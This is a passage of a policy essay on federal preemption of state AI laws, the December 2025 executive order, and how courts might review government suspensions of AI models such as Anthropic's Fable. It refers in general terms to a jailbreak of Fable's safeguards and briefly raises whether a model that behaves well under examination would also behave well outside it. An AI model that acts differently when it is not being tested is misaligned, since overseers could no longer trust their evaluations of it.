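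Preemption would weaken the limit to a degree that depends on its wording. A federal law can set a floor, which leaves the states free to be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 include both:

| Measure | Effect on state AI laws | What a state could do if federal officials protected a company |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Overrides state laws for three years | Use general laws, such as consumer protection, if the clause spares them |
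| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws | The same, with no reported end date |
| The three bills before Congress in December 2026 | Leave stronger state laws in force | Enforce its own safety law |
| Executive order of December 2025 | Cannot override them by itself | Enforce its own safety law, at the risk of a federal lawsuit and lost grants |

A three-year limit is better than a permanent override because states would get their authority back if the federal regulator turned out to be captured or idle. But three years is still a long time in AI, given how much more capable models became between 2023 and 2026.

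The December 2025 order shows what a president can do without Congress. According to The Standing (2025), it directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify conflicting state laws and make some broadband funding depend on compliance, and asked other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. Congress had repeatedly refused to restrict state AI laws by statute. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* records, and an attempt to add preemption to a defence bill also failed.

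Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court* argued that the order would fail in court. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and there is no federal frontier safety statute for SB 53 to conflict with. The order also did not stop Illinois and California from later passing AI audit laws. A poorer state that depends on broadband money may be easier to discourage, and the public would not hear about bills its legislators decided not to introduce.

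### Fifty regulators and one national market

Opponents of state laws reply that these laws are also undemocratic. One state's statute can change what a developer does in the other forty-nine, whose voters did not elect the legislators who wrote it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Be It Enacted* (2025) warns of overregulation by the states and welcomes President Trump's call for a federal framework.

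A state that banned a model might also take it away from the rest of the country. The federal order in June had a similar effect. It applied only to foreigners, but Americans lost the models too because Anthropic could not separate its users. However, a company can work out a customer's state more easily than their nationality.

If every state had a veto, wrongly blocked models would be a severe problem. Suppose fifty regulators decided independently, each with a 2 percent chance of wrongly blocking a safe model. The chance that at least one would block it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. Fifty regulators would also be less likely than one to miss a dangerous model, but the improvement would be smaller than if their decisions were independent, because they would mostly read the same reports from the same company.

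The objection is much weaker against the disclosure and audit laws that states have passed, since none of them lets an official block a release. Congress could therefore give the power to stop a release to one federal regulator, so that no single state could veto a model for the whole country, while both the states and the federal government could use disclosure rules, audits and lawsuits. If one state's rule proved unreasonable, Congress could override it and leave the others in place.

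### Secrecy, urgency and technical complexity

Sceptics can accept every one of these limits and still expect them to fail for AI. The evidence that a model is dangerous may also show how to carry out an attack, so officials will classify it. The written reasons will then be empty, and the company will have to argue against evidence it cannot see. An official who believes a cyberattack is hours away will act first and hold the hearing later. By the time a judge rules, the company will have settled or replaced the model. The judge will also struggle to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one, and will tend to trust the government's experts. Time limits will not help if nobody outside the government can tell whether the danger has passed. Even keeping the regulator separate from procurement will be hard, because many of the officials who understand offensive hacking work for the military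 and intelligence agencies that want to use the models.

Wilf-Townsend, who does not oppose regulation, expects that the executive branch will often be able to make an "essentially unreviewable assertion" that a model is unfit for release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes broad executive discretion as the Trump administration's preferred way of governing, so officials may not want better procedures even where such procedures are practical.

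Secrecy does not rule out judicial review, because judges can read classified evidence in private, and lawyers with security clearances can sometimes argue about it. A judge can also recognize that the government has provided very little evidence without understanding hacking. In August, Judge Lin made the government produce its reasons for punishing Anthropic over the Pentagon contract, and in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) she called that record "slim". A different court sided with the Pentagon a month later, so judicial review does not always restrain the government. Still, officials who know that a judge will read the file have a reason to document the basis for their decisions. In the Fable case, the secrecy also seems to have been largely unnecessary, because Anthropic described the bypass in general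 terms on June 30 without giving attackers instructions.

Urgency justifies acting before a hearing, but not skipping it, and a judge could review a provisional suspension within days. The June decision was also less sudden than it looked, because government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch. That would have been the time to agree on how serious a jailbreak must be before a model is taken off the market. A standard written in advance also protects the public, because a company that has accepted it can't easily claim later that a jailbreak of its own model doesn't count.

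Technical complexity is the hardest of the three to answer. Some questions can be tested quickly, such as whether older models can write the same exploit code. An independent tester could have repeated Anthropic's comparison for a court within days. Other questions have no such test, such as whether a model that behaved well in an examination would also behave well outside it. A judge who faces that question will have to rely on somebody else's judgement, and both the company and the government will have an interest in the answer. A law can help most by giving a third group of experts the same access to the model before anyone needs their opinion.
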